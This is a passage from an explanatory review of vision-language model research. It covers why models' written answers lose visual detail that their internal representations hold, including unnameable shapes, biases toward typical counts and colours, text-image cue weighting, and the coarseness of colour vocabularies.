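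Unnameable points may also be harder for reasons unrelated to words. A junction between two metal tubes, for example, looks much like other junctions. Accuracy was lower on unnameable points by 7 percentage points for representation matching and by 17.4 for the best written answers. As a rough estimate, extra visual difficulty could account for 7 of those 17.4 percentage points, which would leave about 10 due to the lack of names.

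The gap was also larger for unnameable points in the other two Qwen3VL models, two of the three InternVL3.5 models and Gemma-3-12B. It was smaller in InternVL3.5-2B (17.4 against 22.8) and Gemma-3-4B (8.4 against 12.3). Both models were close to guessing when they answered directly, even on nameable points. Shahgir and colleagues suggest that they lack the basic ability the task requires. That seems reasonable, but it means the effect appears only in models that are already fairly capable.

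The invented shapes produced the largest gaps. Reasoning step by step lowered Qwen3VL-8B's accuracy on them by 19.4 points, from 57.1% to 37.7%. In one example, the 2B model described the reference squiggle as a tangled mass with a "roof-like" top, reported the same roof on the wrong candidate and chose that candidate. It had replaced the outline with a loose description and reasoned from that. Reasoning had a smaller effect on the other models, changing their accuracy on invented shapes by between −8.4 and +2.7 points.

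Squiggles lack names, but they also look more alike than stars and circles do, and people would probably find them harder to match too. A better test would keep the shapes the same and change only whether they have names. Shahgir and colleagues did this with two small models. Accuracy rose after the models learned arbitrary names for the squiggles, though training on the matching task itself worked better. This comes close to meeting the third condition for a language-shaped error, that changing the vocabulary changes the error.

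The results for faces are weaker evidence. Qwen3VL-8B was much better with celebrities than with strangers, but so was representation matching, so the gap between the two methods was nearly the same for both groups (7.6 and 8.4 points). Most of the advantage with celebrities was therefore already in the representations. This fits the earlier finding that training on captions sharpens whatever the captions name. The advantage might also be partly an artefact, because the researchers used an image generator to make several pictures of each person, and a generator that has learned a celebrity's face may keep it more consistent than a stranger's. There were also only eight to eleven celebrities for each model.

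Matching paintings by style gave similarly mixed results. With step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3VL-8B picked the painting by the same artist 73.0% of the time when it could name the artists and 37.2% when it couldn't. Representation matching scored 68.2% and 51.2%, so step-by-step reasoning did worse than representation matching only for artists the model couldn't name. The artists a model can name may be the ones whose styles are easiest to recognise.

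### The logit lens

The written reasoning shows that models use names when they explain an answer. To find out whether names also appear inside the model before it writes anything, Shahgir and colleagues used a method called the logit lens. In its last step, a language model multiplies its final representation by a matrix *U*, which gives a score for every entry in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies that step early, to the representation *h* at some layer *ℓ*:

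$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(U\cdot\mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

LayerNorm rescales the numbers to the range *U* was trained on. The entry with the highest probability is the word the model would produce if it stopped at that layer. Researchers can make this calculation for any token, including the visual token for one patch of a picture.

In Gemma3-12B, the lens gave unrelated words such as "and" and "in" for a patch of a star through roughly the first 30 layers. Around layers 31 to 33 it gave "triangle", "reddish" and "pointed", then "star" at about layer 34, and then "five", presumably for the number of points. For a patch from a picture of the singer Jungkook, it gave "Jungkook" and then "BTS", his band. For a patch of an invented shape, it gave "legs", although the shape had none.

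A single odd word proves little, so the researchers also measured how much the decoded words differed between things. For example, if one shape's patches decode to "star", "pointed" and "red", and another's to "circle", "round" and "red", the shapes share one of five distinct words, so their Jaccard distance (one minus the shared fraction) is 0.8. In both Gemma3-12B and Qwen3VL-8B, the average distance was consistently higher for common shapes and celebrities than for invented shapes and unknown faces. In Gemma, the decoded words had little to do with the picture until about layer 30, so the later layers matter most for this comparison.

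The logit lens can only return entries in the model's vocabulary. Even if a model encoded the exact outline of a squiggle and used it well, the lens would still return some irrelevant word. "Legs" therefore shows that the model had no good name for that patch, but it doesn't show that the outline was missing. Representation matching was right for 89.3% of the invented shapes in the same model, which suggests that the model had encoded much of the outline.

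### When the evidence reaches the answer

A model can also fail to use visual evidence that is easy to put into words, like the number of legs on a bird. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, probes often found the right count in a model's middle layers when the model answered with the familiar one. The paper also tested when that evidence affects the answer, using 197 pairs of pictures, such as an ostrich with two legs and an edited copy with three. Qwen2.5-VL-3B was right about 138 of the normal pictures but only 6 of the edited ones. For 131 of those 138, it gave the same answer after the edit.

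For each pair, the researchers measured how far the edit moved a probe's reading towards the new count at each layer, and how far it moved the model's final preference between the two counts. In layers 12 to 23, the two shifts were only weakly related (a slope of 0.123), so pairs in which the extra leg strongly affected these middle layers were only slightly more likely to show a large change in the output. In layers 24 to 35, the shifts were much more closely related (a slope of 0.876).

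Some increase is expected because late layers are closer to the output. The researchers therefore tested for a causal effect by running the model on the normal picture while replacing the state of the prompt's last token, at one layer, with its state from the edited picture. They measured the change in the logit margin, the model's score for the new count minus its score for the familiar one. Swapping the state in early layers barely changed the margin. Swapping it just before layer 27 moved the margin by 0.067, and swapping it after that layer's attention step, in which a token draws information from earlier tokens, moved it by 0.227. The rest of layer 27 added nothing.

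At the output the change was 0.301. A swap there reproduces the entire effect of the edit, so this was also the total effect of the extra leg, and it was small. On average, the extra leg multiplied the odds of the right count against the familiar one by about 1.35, which will seldom change the answer of a model that starts out strongly favouring "two".

The swap changed only one token, while the visual tokens still came from the normal picture. Later layers could draw on those tokens again and undo the change, so the small effect in the middle layers doesn't prove that the model ignores evidence there. The causal test also covered only the 3B model. The correlational test showed a similar late rise in two 7B models, one Qwen and one LLaVA, but it began 59% of the way through the layers in one and 77% in the other.

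### Visual tokens that resemble text

Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Overwrites Vision*, instead attribute the problem to the form in which visual information enters the language model. They argue that training pulls visual tokens too far towards the region of the representation space that text occupies, which they call over-alignment. Some alignment is necessary, because the language model's attention has to compare visual tokens with words. But they think the pull also adds a component that reflects general patterns of language rather than the picture.

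To find that component, they collected the embeddings of tokens from captions and calculated their mean *m* and their principal components *k*₁, *k*₂ and so on, which are the directions in which the embeddings vary most. The leading components were almost the same whichever set of captions they used. Visual tokens overlapped heavily with the space these components span, and much less once the leading ones were left out. The remedy is to remove the first few from each visual token *v*:

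$$v_{\text{debiased}} = v - \sum_{i=1}^{n}\big((v-m)\cdot k_i\big)\,k_i$$

The dot product measures how far the token lies from the text average along direction *kᵢ*, and the formula subtracts that distance. Afterwards, every visual token has the same value along those *n* directions, so the directions can no longer be used to distinguish one patch from another. The method needs no retraining, although Saini and colleagues also tried it while training the connector. In the training experiments, *n* was 2.

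The table shows its effect without retraining. The first measure is the percentage of captions that mention at least one object not in the picture. Recall is the percentage of objects in the picture that the captions mention. The last column shows results on a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present.

| Model | Captions with an absent object | Recall | Yes-or-no score |
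|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.2 → 29.8 | 67.1 → 67.5 | 87.3 → 88.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 52.8 → 45.6 | 77.9 → 75.1 | 82.8 → 83.8 |

This is a clear gain for Qwen, whose captions included fewer invented objects and no fewer real ones. LLaVA's captions also included fewer invented objects, but they left out more real ones, so some of the improvement may come from mentioning fewer objects overall. When Saini and colleagues built the subtraction into the connector's training, Qwen's captions of satellite and aerial images scored 74.7, compared with 72.3 after ordinary training on the same data.

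Another of their experiments links the errors more closely to language. They chose pictures that contained a dining table but none of the things that often appear with one in text, such as people, cups and bottles. The unmodified model often reported them anyway, and the subtraction cut such reports by more than half on average.

There is weaker evidence that the removed component was hiding visual detail. Removing two directions can't add information, and a linear probe on the original tokens could have learned to ignore them. Saini and colleagues' probes still recognised everyday objects better after the removal, probably because the remaining information became easier to use. Those objects all have names, though. The method makes models less likely to mention a cup that isn't there, but the experiments don't test whether it helps with the angle of a needle or the junction of two tubes.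 Applying it to the dot-matching task would be a good test. If over-alignment is why models neglect unnameable detail, removing the two directions should help more with unnameable points than with nameable ones.

### Missing words or missing practice

The most serious rival explanation is that models do badly on fine distinctions because they have had little practice with them. Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, trained linear probes on the encoder and the connector of several VLMs and compared them with the written answers. For LLaVA-1.5-7B they found:

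| Task | Probe on encoder | Probe on connector | Written answer | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 96.8% | 95.8% | 90.2% | 6.6% |
| Bird species | 92.2% | 87.3% | 34.6% | 6.6% |
| Dog breeds | 91.9% | 88.7% | 19.9% | 6.6% |
| Counting one to four objects | 93.0% | 94.0% | 81.0% | 25% |
| Above, below, left or right | 50.2% | 51.0% | 63.0% | 25% |

The large gap for dog breeds can't come from a lack of words. Breeds have names, the question listed them as options, and Chandhok and colleagues cite evidence that language models learn a good deal about such categories from text alone. They point to the data used to train the connector and the language model together, in which only about 1,100 of 665,000 examples (0.17%) concerned dog breeds. A larger language model closed only part of the gap. In the related LLaVA-NEXT, the accuracy of written answers about breeds rose from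 31.0% with 7 billion parameters to 49.4% with 34 billion, while the encoder probe's accuracy stayed near 91%.

This explanation is plausible, but Chandhok and colleagues didn't test it by adding breed examples and retraining. The comparison also favours the probes, which had learned from labelled pictures of the same breeds used in the test. Still, the comparison shows that having a name is not enough. The model must also be trained to connect that name to what the encoder provides.

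The results for unnameable points are hard to interpret because things without names also tend to be scarce in the training data, and sorting points by whether they have names can't separate the two causes. Small models improved after direct training in matching shapes, without learning names for them, which suggests that practice is the more basic cause. If so, names matter mainly because most of a model's practice consists of describing pictures in words.

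The language model can also restore missing visual detail. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* blocked the exchange of information between the patches showing part of an object, such as a cat's ear, and the rest of the picture. Most parts became hard to identify when this exchange was blocked in both the vision encoder and the language model. Blocking it only in the encoder did much less harm, because the language model rebuilt most of what was missing. However, the experiment counted a part as identified when its name ranked highly under the logit lens, so it could detect only restored details that have names. It doesn't show whether a language model can also restore a detail it has no word for.

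On the spatial task in the table, the written answers beat the probes, which reverses the usual pattern. LLaVA-1.5 with 13 billion parameters scored 74.0%, against 50.5% for the probe on its encoder. Chandhok and colleagues conclude that the encoder loses spatial information and that the language model makes up for some of the loss. But the language model scored only 25.6% without a picture, so the encoder must have supplied the positions of the objects. The probe probably missed them because the researchers first averaged all the patches into one list, which blurs where each object was. The probe's low score therefore probably makes the encoder look worse than it is.

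CLIP's text encoder shows a clearer loss of spatial relations. In *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, Garg and Shani (2026) changed one relation in a caption, for example from "on" to "beneath", and compared CLIP's summaries of the two captions. Their cosine similarity was 0.992, compared with 0.943 when a colour was changed. Garg and Shani also trained a probe to identify the relation in the original captions and tested it on the edited ones. Its accuracy minus chance was 0.93 on the representation of the relation word but only 0.07 on the summary. A simple count of the words in the caption scored 0.37.

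Most of these captions contained several sentences. When CLIP was given only the edited sentence, its summary kept about half of the word-count signal, compared with a fifth for the full caption. The loss is large either way, and it affects even common words like "on". It can't directly explain a wrong answer from a VLM like LLaVA, which uses CLIP's image encoder but not its text encoder. But it may matter indirectly, because if the summaries for "on" and "beneath" are almost identical, training the image encoder to match pictures to them would have done little to make it represent the difference.

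### Which models the evidence covers

All of the models in these experiments have downloadable weights, because measuring a probe-report gap requires access to a model's representations. Most are fairly small, with 2 to 14 billion parameters. The newest are the Qwen3VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3 models that Shahgir and colleagues tested. Even *A failure of Imagination*, an October 2026 study of how VLMs use visual representations, concentrates on Qwen 2.5 and Pixtral. Its method requires the weights of a language model from before and after its training on images, and few developers publish both.

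Results for different sizes of Qwen3VL suggest what larger models might do. As the model grew from 2 to 8 billion parameters, the gap for nameable points shrank from 11.3 to 3.3 points, but the gap for unnameable ones shrank only from 18.0 to 13.7. For invented shapes, it fell from 45.2 to 29.0. Representation matching hardly changed on the nameable and unnameable points, so the larger models mostly made better use of information that the smaller ones also had.

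That trend may not hold for the leading commercial models of late 2026, which may be far larger and trained differently. Researchers outside the companies could still give those models the written half of the test, with stars and squiggles. Much higher accuracy on stars than on squiggles would show that the models struggle with shapes they can't name, but only someone with access to the models' representations could tell whether they contained the detail missing from the answers.

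## How expectations about the typical case pull reports away from the evidence

When a model reports two legs on a three-legged ostrich, it is relying on the usual number instead of the picture. This tendency can be useful, because leaning towards the typical value makes estimates from noisy measurements more accurate on average. But it makes estimates less accurate for unusual cases, which are often the ones an engineer or a doctor most needs to know about.

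### The pull of one category

Suppose a factory's motors run at 70°C on average when they work normally, with a standard deviation of 4 degrees, so about two thirds of them are between 66 and 74°C. Their temperature sensors have random errors with a standard deviation of 3 degrees. When a sensor reads 76°C, the motor is probably a little cooler than 76°C. Motors at 74°C are more common than motors at 78°C, so the reading is more likely to be 2 degrees too high than 2 degrees too low.

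To find the best correction, call the true temperature *t*, the sensor's error *n* and the reading *x* = *t* + *n*. An estimate that mixes the reading with the category mean *μ* has the form *wx* + (1 − *w*)*μ*. Its error is *wn* − (1 − *w*)(*t* − *μ*). If the sensor's errors have standard deviation $\sigma_n$ and the category has standard deviation $\sigma_c$, the average squared error is $w^2\sigma_n^2 + (1-w)^2\sigma_c^2$. Choosing the *w* that makes this smallest gives

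$$\hat{t} = \frac{\sigma_c^2}{\sigma_c^2+\sigma_n^2}\,x + \frac{\sigma_n^2}{\sigma_c^2+\sigma_n^2}\,\mu$$

For the motors, the reading gets a weight of 16/25, or 0.64, and the mean gets 0.36, so a reading of 76 gives an estimate of 73.8. The mean gets more weight when the sensor is noisier. If the sensor were twice as noisy, the mean would get 0.69 and the same reading would give an estimate of 71.8. Huttenlocher, Hedges and Duncan used this idea in 1991 to explain how categories bias people's estimates, and Feldman, Griffiths and Morgan applied it to several categories at once in 2009.

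### Two categories

Now suppose that half the motors are overheating and form a second category, "high", with a mean of 90°C and the same standard deviation of 4. The sensor doesn't show which category a motor belongs to. The best estimate therefore works out the answer for each category separately and averages the answers, weighting each by the probability of its category given the reading:

$$\hat{t} = \sum_c P(c\mid x)\,\hat{t}_c \qquad\text{with}\qquad P(\text{high}\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{0.8(80-x)}}$$

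At a reading of 78, the estimate would be 75.1 if the motor were normal and 82.3 if it were high. The probability of "high" is 17%, so the weighted average of the two estimates is 76.3.

| Reading | Probability of "high" | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 68°C | under 0.01% | 68.7°C |
| 72°C | 0.2% | 71.3°C |
| 78°C | 17% | 76.3°C |
| 82°C | 83% | 83.7°C |

The readings of 68 and 72 degrees fall in the same category, and the gap between them shrinks by about a third, from 4 degrees to 2.6. The gap between 78 and 82, which are on opposite sides of the category boundary, nearly doubles to 7.3 degrees.

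This looks just like categorical perception, but the sensor was equally precise at every temperature. If a model's reports follow this pattern, its vision encoder may still be working well. A system that had recorded thousands of motor temperatures, but had no data containing the words "normal" and "high", would make the same corrections. Language matters if the model's vocabulary determines which categories it uses, or if it learned from text what is typical.

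### Better on average, worse for unusual cases

Correcting the raw readings reduces the typical error (root mean square) for the normal motors from 3 degrees to 2.4. With one category, the correction improves estimates for motors within 6.4 degrees of the mean, about nine in ten of them, and makes estimates worse for the rest. For a motor at 60°C, the corrected estimate averages 63.6°C, and the typical error rises from 3 degrees to 4.1.

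An engineer watching for changes would also see a rise from 68 to 72 as a rise of only 2.6 degrees. In principle the engineer could undo the correction, because a higher reading always gives a higher estimate. That requires a report with enough decimal places, as well as the mean and the weights, which nobody knows for a VLM. If the model rounds its estimate or replaces it with a word, differences between readings are easier to lose because the correction has already shrunk them.

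### Do models drift towards the mean?

Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, tested nine models with a benchmark called BayesBench. The models estimated the position of a marker on a line, the ratio of two line lengths, the straight-line distance between the ends of a winding path, and the duration of a conversation. The first three tasks came as text, an image or both. Each session used a limited range of values, and the prompt included earlier trials and the model's answers to them, so a model could infer which values were typical.

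In one of the line-ratio experiments, Llama-4 Maverick's answers drifted towards the middle of the session's range, much as people's do in similar tasks. The one-category formula fitted the model's answers well. But Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this drift proves little, because any tendency to answer near a fixed value would produce the same pattern.

They therefore checked whether the weight on the mean changed when it should, such as rising when the image is blurred. They made five changes like blurring in each of three tasks, giving a model one point when the weight rose or stayed the same and subtracting one when it fell. Out of a possible 15, GPT-5 Mini scored about 12 and Llama-4 Maverick about 11, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored less than 1. The score is lenient because it ignores the size of the change and includes a point even when the weight stays the same.

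GPT-5 Mini also shows that an accurate model can combine evidence poorly. On the path task, its error was 1% of the error from a constant guess with text alone, and 20% with the image alone. With both, it should have given the image well under 1% of the weight, but the image still affected its answers. A benchmark that measured only its accuracy on text would not detect this.

Words in the prompt can also move the mean. When the prompt gave a deliberately misleading range for earlier values, the models' errors generally grew. But BayesBench's tasks used numerical ranges rather than named categories, so they don't test whether reports exaggerate differences across a word boundary.

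### When the text and the picture disagree

A sentence can act as a category too. "The pressure is between 4 and 7 bar" gives a range with a midpoint, and a model might lean towards that midpoint as it would towards a mean. Xie and Alanwar tested this with six VLMs. The models estimated the position of a marker on a ruled line from 0 to 1, using a picture blurred to varying degrees and a sentence that gave either an exact position or a range. On some trials the two sources disagreed by 0.05 or 0.10, so Xie and Alanwar could infer from the answers how much weight the models gave each source.

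The researchers compared the weight the model gives the image with the weight an ideal observer would give it. The ideal observer is a calculation that combines the two sources as well as possible, given how accurately the model reads the image. A slope of 1 means that the model's weight on the image rises and falls as much as the ideal weight does. The result depends on how the calculation represents the range. It can treat every position as equally likely, which fits the wording best, or treat positions near the middle as more likely, following a bell curve.

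| Model | Slope, all positions equally likely | Slope, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| Idefics3-8B | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 0.11 | 0.23 |

All six models gave the image more weight when it deserved more, but on the stricter comparison the increase was only 11 to 82% of what it should have been. Between 39 and 78% of the answers were exactly the midpoint of the range stated in the text, so a model with an average weight of 0.3 on the image may have answered with the midpoint most of the time and read the image the rest of the time. A model that answered with the midpoint would report 5.5 bar for a gauge needle anywhere in the green zone between 4 and 7.

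Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, studied answers in words. They gave four VLMs 2,765 questions, each with a passage and a picture that supported different answers. For example, the passage might describe a grey sky while the picture showed a blue one. They replaced some of the words in the passage at random, blurred the picture, and predicted the model's preference with

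$$s = \pi_0 + \beta_T e_T + \beta_V e_V$$

*s* is the log-odds of the passage's answer against the picture's answer, so it is positive when the model favours the passage. The prior *π*₀ is the same quantity when the model sees only the question. The evidence terms *e*<sub>T</sub> and *e*<sub>V</sub> are the shifts in the log-odds that the passage and the picture each cause on their own, and *β*<sub>T</sub> and *β*<sub>V</sub> are weights fitted to the model's behaviour. An unbiased observer that treated the two sources as independent would have weights of 1.

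The researchers fitted the formula's weights on cases where at most one source was degraded and tested them on cases where both were. The formula explained 80 to 86% of the variance in preferences for three of the models and 69% for Gemma3. A rule that followed the more confident source did much worse, which suggests that the models combine evidence from both sources.

This result may be compatible with the copying that Xie and Alanwar found, though the two seem to conflict. Barua and colleagues looked at the probabilities of the answers, while Xie and Alanwar looked at the answers themselves and had set the models always to choose the most likely token. A model might blend the evidence in its probabilities and still output a copied number.

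The formula also helps explain why models often follow text. Passages gave 1.4 to 3.8 times as much evidence as pictures, as expected, since a passage states its answer outright. Qwen3.5-4B gave the passage only about two thirds as much weight as the picture. On questions about documents, the passage's evidence was 1.44 times as strong as the picture's, so the two sources nearly balanced. On street scenes and similar photographs, it was 2.88 times as strong, so the model usually followed the passage. A model can therefore repeat a mistaken clinical note even if it doesn't generally give words more weight than pictures.

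The study is less informative about expectations because the researchers varied the evidence but not the prior. When they also let the weight on the prior vary, it was close to 1 for three of the models and between 0.53 and 0.66 for Qwen3.5.

### Extra legs and blue strawberries

Counting the parts of familiar things is a harder test of a model's expectations. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of such things, adding a leg to a puma, a fourth stripe to an Adidas logo or a row to a chessboard. They tested five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. All five were right about every unaltered picture. On the altered ones, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers matched the usual number.

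Even the 17% figure overstates the models' accuracy, because one of the seven categories consisted of yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, where guessing is right half the time. The average for the other six was about 11%, and for animals it was 2%. Asking the models to rely only on the image, or to check their answers, raised overall accuracy by less than 3 points.

Removing the background helped much more, raising accuracy to 38.14% and cutting the share of usual answers to 35.12%. This fits the idea that recognising the object triggers the expectation, but removing the background may also have made the parts easier to find. The researchers cropped photographs of animals to the lower half, so the legs filled more of the picture.

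A linear probe trained on the vision encoder of a small model, LLaVA-OneVision with a 0.5-billion-parameter language model, distinguished four-legged from five-legged animals with 95.26% accuracy. The model's written answers were right only 49.71% of the time, and it answered "four" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals. Some of this gap reflects poor counting in general, because the model was right only 65.52% of the time when it had to tell four plain rectangles from five, a task with no usual number to fall back on.

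*Pixels Versus Priors* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) found nearly the opposite with colours. The researchers recoloured familiar objects, such as turning a red strawberry blue, and asked three models "What color is this strawberry?" Accuracy was 82–84% with the altered colours and 82–87% with the normal ones, so expectations about the usual colour did little harm. When the question was "What color are most strawberries?", accuracy fell from 84–87% with a normal picture to 38–47% with an altered one. The models often answered from the picture rather than from what they had learned, even when the question asked about the usual colour.

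When LLaVA-Next was asked about most strawberries, the usual answer often became more probable in the middle to late layers, but the colour in the picture overtook it near the end. This order also differed from that for the altered-count pictures described earlier, where the prediction shifted towards the familiar number in the later layers.

The weighted-average formula may explain why the results differ. The colour of a blue strawberry on a white background is strong evidence, spread over many patches, while an extra leg is a small detail that the model has to find and count. If the evidence for the leg reaches the language model only weakly, the model should give more weight to the usual number. This explanation is only plausible, because the two studies used different models and neither varied the strength of the evidence for colours and counts together.

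Golovanevsky and colleagues could also change whether the model answered from the picture or from the typical case. They took the model's hidden state (its representation at the last token of the prompt) for the "this" question, subtracted the one for the "most" question, and averaged the difference over many pictures. Adding that average to the hidden state in a few middle-to-late layers switched 92.5% of colour answers from the usual colour to the one in the picture. Switching them the other way worked only 46 to 57% of the time.

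### Expectations from text and from images

A model's expectation that a puma has four legs could come from text or from thousands of photographs of pumas. Only an expectation learned from text is clearly an effect of language, and most of these experiments can't distinguish the two sources.

Some expectations come from the picture itself. Vo and colleagues drew grids in which the number of dots or tally marks in each cell followed a regular pattern, then changed one cell. The models couldn't have memorised these grids, yet 43.45% of their answers about the odd cell gave the number that fit the pattern. So the bias towards the typical case doesn't depend on a fact learned from text.

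Models might also learn people's perceptual errors from what people write about pictures. Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion*, showed people and five VLMs a slanted line that, if extended, would hit the top dot in a column of 11. On average, people and all five models, including GPT-5.5 Instant and Gemini 3.5 Flash, chose dots well below it. A linear probe on Qwen2.5-VL-32B's vision encoder predicted the correct dot with an average error of 0.71 dots, while the model's answers were off by 4 to 6.

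The evidence for a gap between the encoder and the answers is convincing, but the evidence for a link to human perception is weaker. On the researchers' scale, the top dot is 0 and the middle one is 5. Three of the five models averaged between 4.9 and 5.2, as a model would if it defaulted to the middle when uncertain. People averaged 4.15. Because the correct dot was always at the end of the column, defaulting to the middle and sharing a human bias would produce the same error. As Watanabe and colleagues suggest, a useful next test would be a picture with the correct dot in the middle.

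In *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of words more directly by first withholding the picture. Given only "Some women are playing __ on the beach", a model might answer "volleyball", although the picture shows women playing soccer and men playing volleyball. The researchers compared the probability of the model's text-only answer with that of the correct word. All five VLMs made more errors with the picture when their preference for the text-only answer was stronger.

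When Gemma 3 4B kept its wrong text-only answer, it still usually identified soccer in the picture (92.9%) and who was playing what (87.5%). But it rejected false statements, such as that the women were playing volleyball, the expected sport, only 16.1% of the time.

In the cleanest comparison, Xie and Alanwar recoloured objects in photographs, such as turning a banana purple, and changed one word in the question about the same picture. They asked either "What color is the banana inside the box?" or "What color is the object inside the box?" Naming the object lowered the probability that models gave to the colour in the picture by 0.04 to 0.09, and the effect was statistically clear in five of the six models. For things with no usual colour, such as cars and cups, naming the object made no difference or helped slightly. In five of the models, the relative effect of naming the object grew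 as the researchers removed more colour from the photograph, as the formula predicts for weaker evidence.

Similarly, when Vo and colleagues wrote the subject's name, such as "Adidas", above the picture, average accuracy fell from 17.05% to 12.56%. Both results meet the second condition for a language-shaped error, because the error changed with the words while the object stayed the same. The effects are modest, though, and most of the counting errors occurred even without the name.

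These comparisons may also understate the role of text, because a model can recognise a banana without seeing the word and then draw on what it has read about bananas. They could instead overstate it, because the word "banana" can bring up an expectation learned from photographs. Separating the effects of text and pictures would require an invented animal. One model could read that the animal has six legs without seeing any pictures of it, while another saw pictures with captions that never mentioned the number. Showing both models a seven-legged one would show how strongly each kind of training pulls the answer back to six.

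## How the words and number tokens of the answer coarsen a report

Even if a model has encoded a colour or a pressure correctly and its expectations haven't biased the value, it has to express that value in tokens, and one token may cover a wide range of values.

### Naming 957 colours

In *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025) showed 957 plain squares of colour to open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and asked, "What would you call this color?" They collected 100 answers per colour from each model. Twenty-one terms, such as "green", "teal" and "maroon", appeared in every model's vocabulary and made up 67.7% of all answers.

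GLM4.1V called a wide range of blues "blue", while Qwen2.5 divided them into "light blue", "blue" and "dark blue". More than 88% of GLM4.1V's answers came from the 21 shared terms, compared with roughly half of Qwen2.5's. The larger vocabularies came mostly from adding words like "light" and "dark", and the models that had them seldom used separate names like "crimson".

The prompt encouraged this by requiring a simple name in everyday language and ruling out technical details and hex codes, which designers use to specify exact colours. The results therefore show how models name colours in ordinary conversation, and models may be able to describe colours much more precisely than that.

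A larger vocabulary also came with less consistent naming. GLM4.1V had 24 names that it gave to at least one colour in all 100 answers, but Qwen2.5 had only two. People are inconsistent too. In *Not All Color Categories Are Equally Stable*, Toganas, Yerkin and colleagues (2026) asked 92 people to name 18 shades of red, yellow and green in Kazakh, Russian or English. The name matched the shade's official hue 74% of the time for strong colours but only 25% for greyish ones. About a quarter of the answers referred to foods, plants or natural materials, such as pistachio or brick, which can pick out a shade more precisely than "light green".

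Gomez-Villa and colleagues repeated their test in nine other languages. The models shared 22 terms in Chinese, 13 in Spanish, 9 in German, 8 in Russian, 7 each in Italian and Portuguese, and 6 each in French, Japanese and Korean. Gomez-Villa and colleagues attribute the differences to uneven training data. Their explanation is plausible, but the counts are a poor measure of what any one model can express, because a term is excluded if even one model doesn't use it. The Italian list, for example, has no plain word for green, red or yellow, although green was the colour named most often in the Italian answers.

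The same colour also got different names on different objects. When the researchers rendered everyday objects and simple solids in all 957 colours, Qwen2.5's use of the shared terms rose from 55% to 90%. InternVL3 added a modifier in about 54% of its answers about sofas but only 6.4% of those about cubes. Light falls differently on a sofa and a cube, so shading, rather than the kind of object, may explain some of this.

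The best evidence that the language model influences the choice of name comes from InternVL models that have the same vision encoder but language models of different sizes. The shared terms made up 73% of answers from the 1-billion-parameter model, 60% from the 8-billion one and 79% from the 14-billion one. "Brown" fell from 10% in the smallest model to 3% in the 8-billion one.

### How much a colour name can convey

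A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Telling 957 colours apart takes log₂ 957, or about 9.9 bits. A choice among 21 terms carries at most log₂ 21, or about 4.4 bits. At least 5.5 bits are therefore lost, and each term covers about 46 colours on average.

A model conveys the full 4.4 bits only if it uses all 21 terms equally often and always gives the same colour the same name. If "green" covers a third of the samples, the answer "green" conveys 1.6 bits. If a model calls one colour "teal" half the time and "turquoise" the other half, one bit of its answer for that colour is random. So Qwen2.5's larger vocabulary conveys less than its size suggests.

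Adding "light" and "dark" versions of every term would give 63 names, which can carry up to 6 bits. Three digits can carry 9.97 bits, just enough to give each of the 957 colours its own number. For the pressure gauge, "low", "normal" and "high" carry at most 1.6 bits, while a reading to the nearest tenth of a bar carries up to 6.7.

### The case for simple vocabularies

Losing detail can be efficient, because a word for every shade would be hard to learn and seldom useful. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, put this trade-off into a formula. In their model, a speaker has a slightly blurred impression *M* of a colour *Y* and chooses a word *W*, from which a listener tries to work out the colour. An efficient vocabulary minimises

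$$F_\beta = I(M;W) - \beta\, I(Y;W)$$

*I(M;W)* is the vocabulary's complexity, the number of bits its words carry about the speaker's impression. *I(Y;W)* is its accuracy, the number of bits they carry about the colour itself. Separate words for two shades that look almost alike add complexity but little accuracy. *β* sets the weight given to accuracy relative to complexity. When *β* is 1 or below, the best vocabulary has a single word for every colour, and as *β* grows, the best vocabulary divides colours into more categories.

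Zaslavsky and colleagues compared this theoretical limit with how speakers of 110 languages and American English named 330 colour chips. All the languages came close to the limit. Their average distance from it was 0.18, where 0 is perfect efficiency. The average was 0.70 under an earlier theory that measured complexity by counting common colour terms.

This is a good defence of everyday colour words, but it depends on what people need to talk about. Zaslavsky and colleagues used the naming data to estimate how often speakers need to refer to each colour, and applied the same average to every language. Someone matching paint or an engineer reading a gauge has different needs, so a vocabulary that is close to ideal for conversation can still leave out what they have to know.

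In *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, Imel and Zaslavsky (2025) had 39 language models name the same 330 colour chips, given as colour coordinates or, for models that accept images, as pictures. Although the models chose from a fixed list of English terms, many of them drew fewer distinctions than English speakers do in everyday naming. Gemini 2.0 and the largest Gemma 3 model came close to English, but Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, did not.

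Imel and Zaslavsky also had models learn invented colour words from one another. In each round, a model saw a few colours with their labels from the previous round, then labelled all 330 colours. The labels started random and became more efficient over the rounds, as they do when people do the same task. Only Gemini 2.0 ended with the range of simple and complex systems that people produce, while the other models ended with simple ones. Something similar might happen when developers train models on captions that other models wrote, although the models in this experiment learned only from examples in a prompt.

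### Do models compress more than people?

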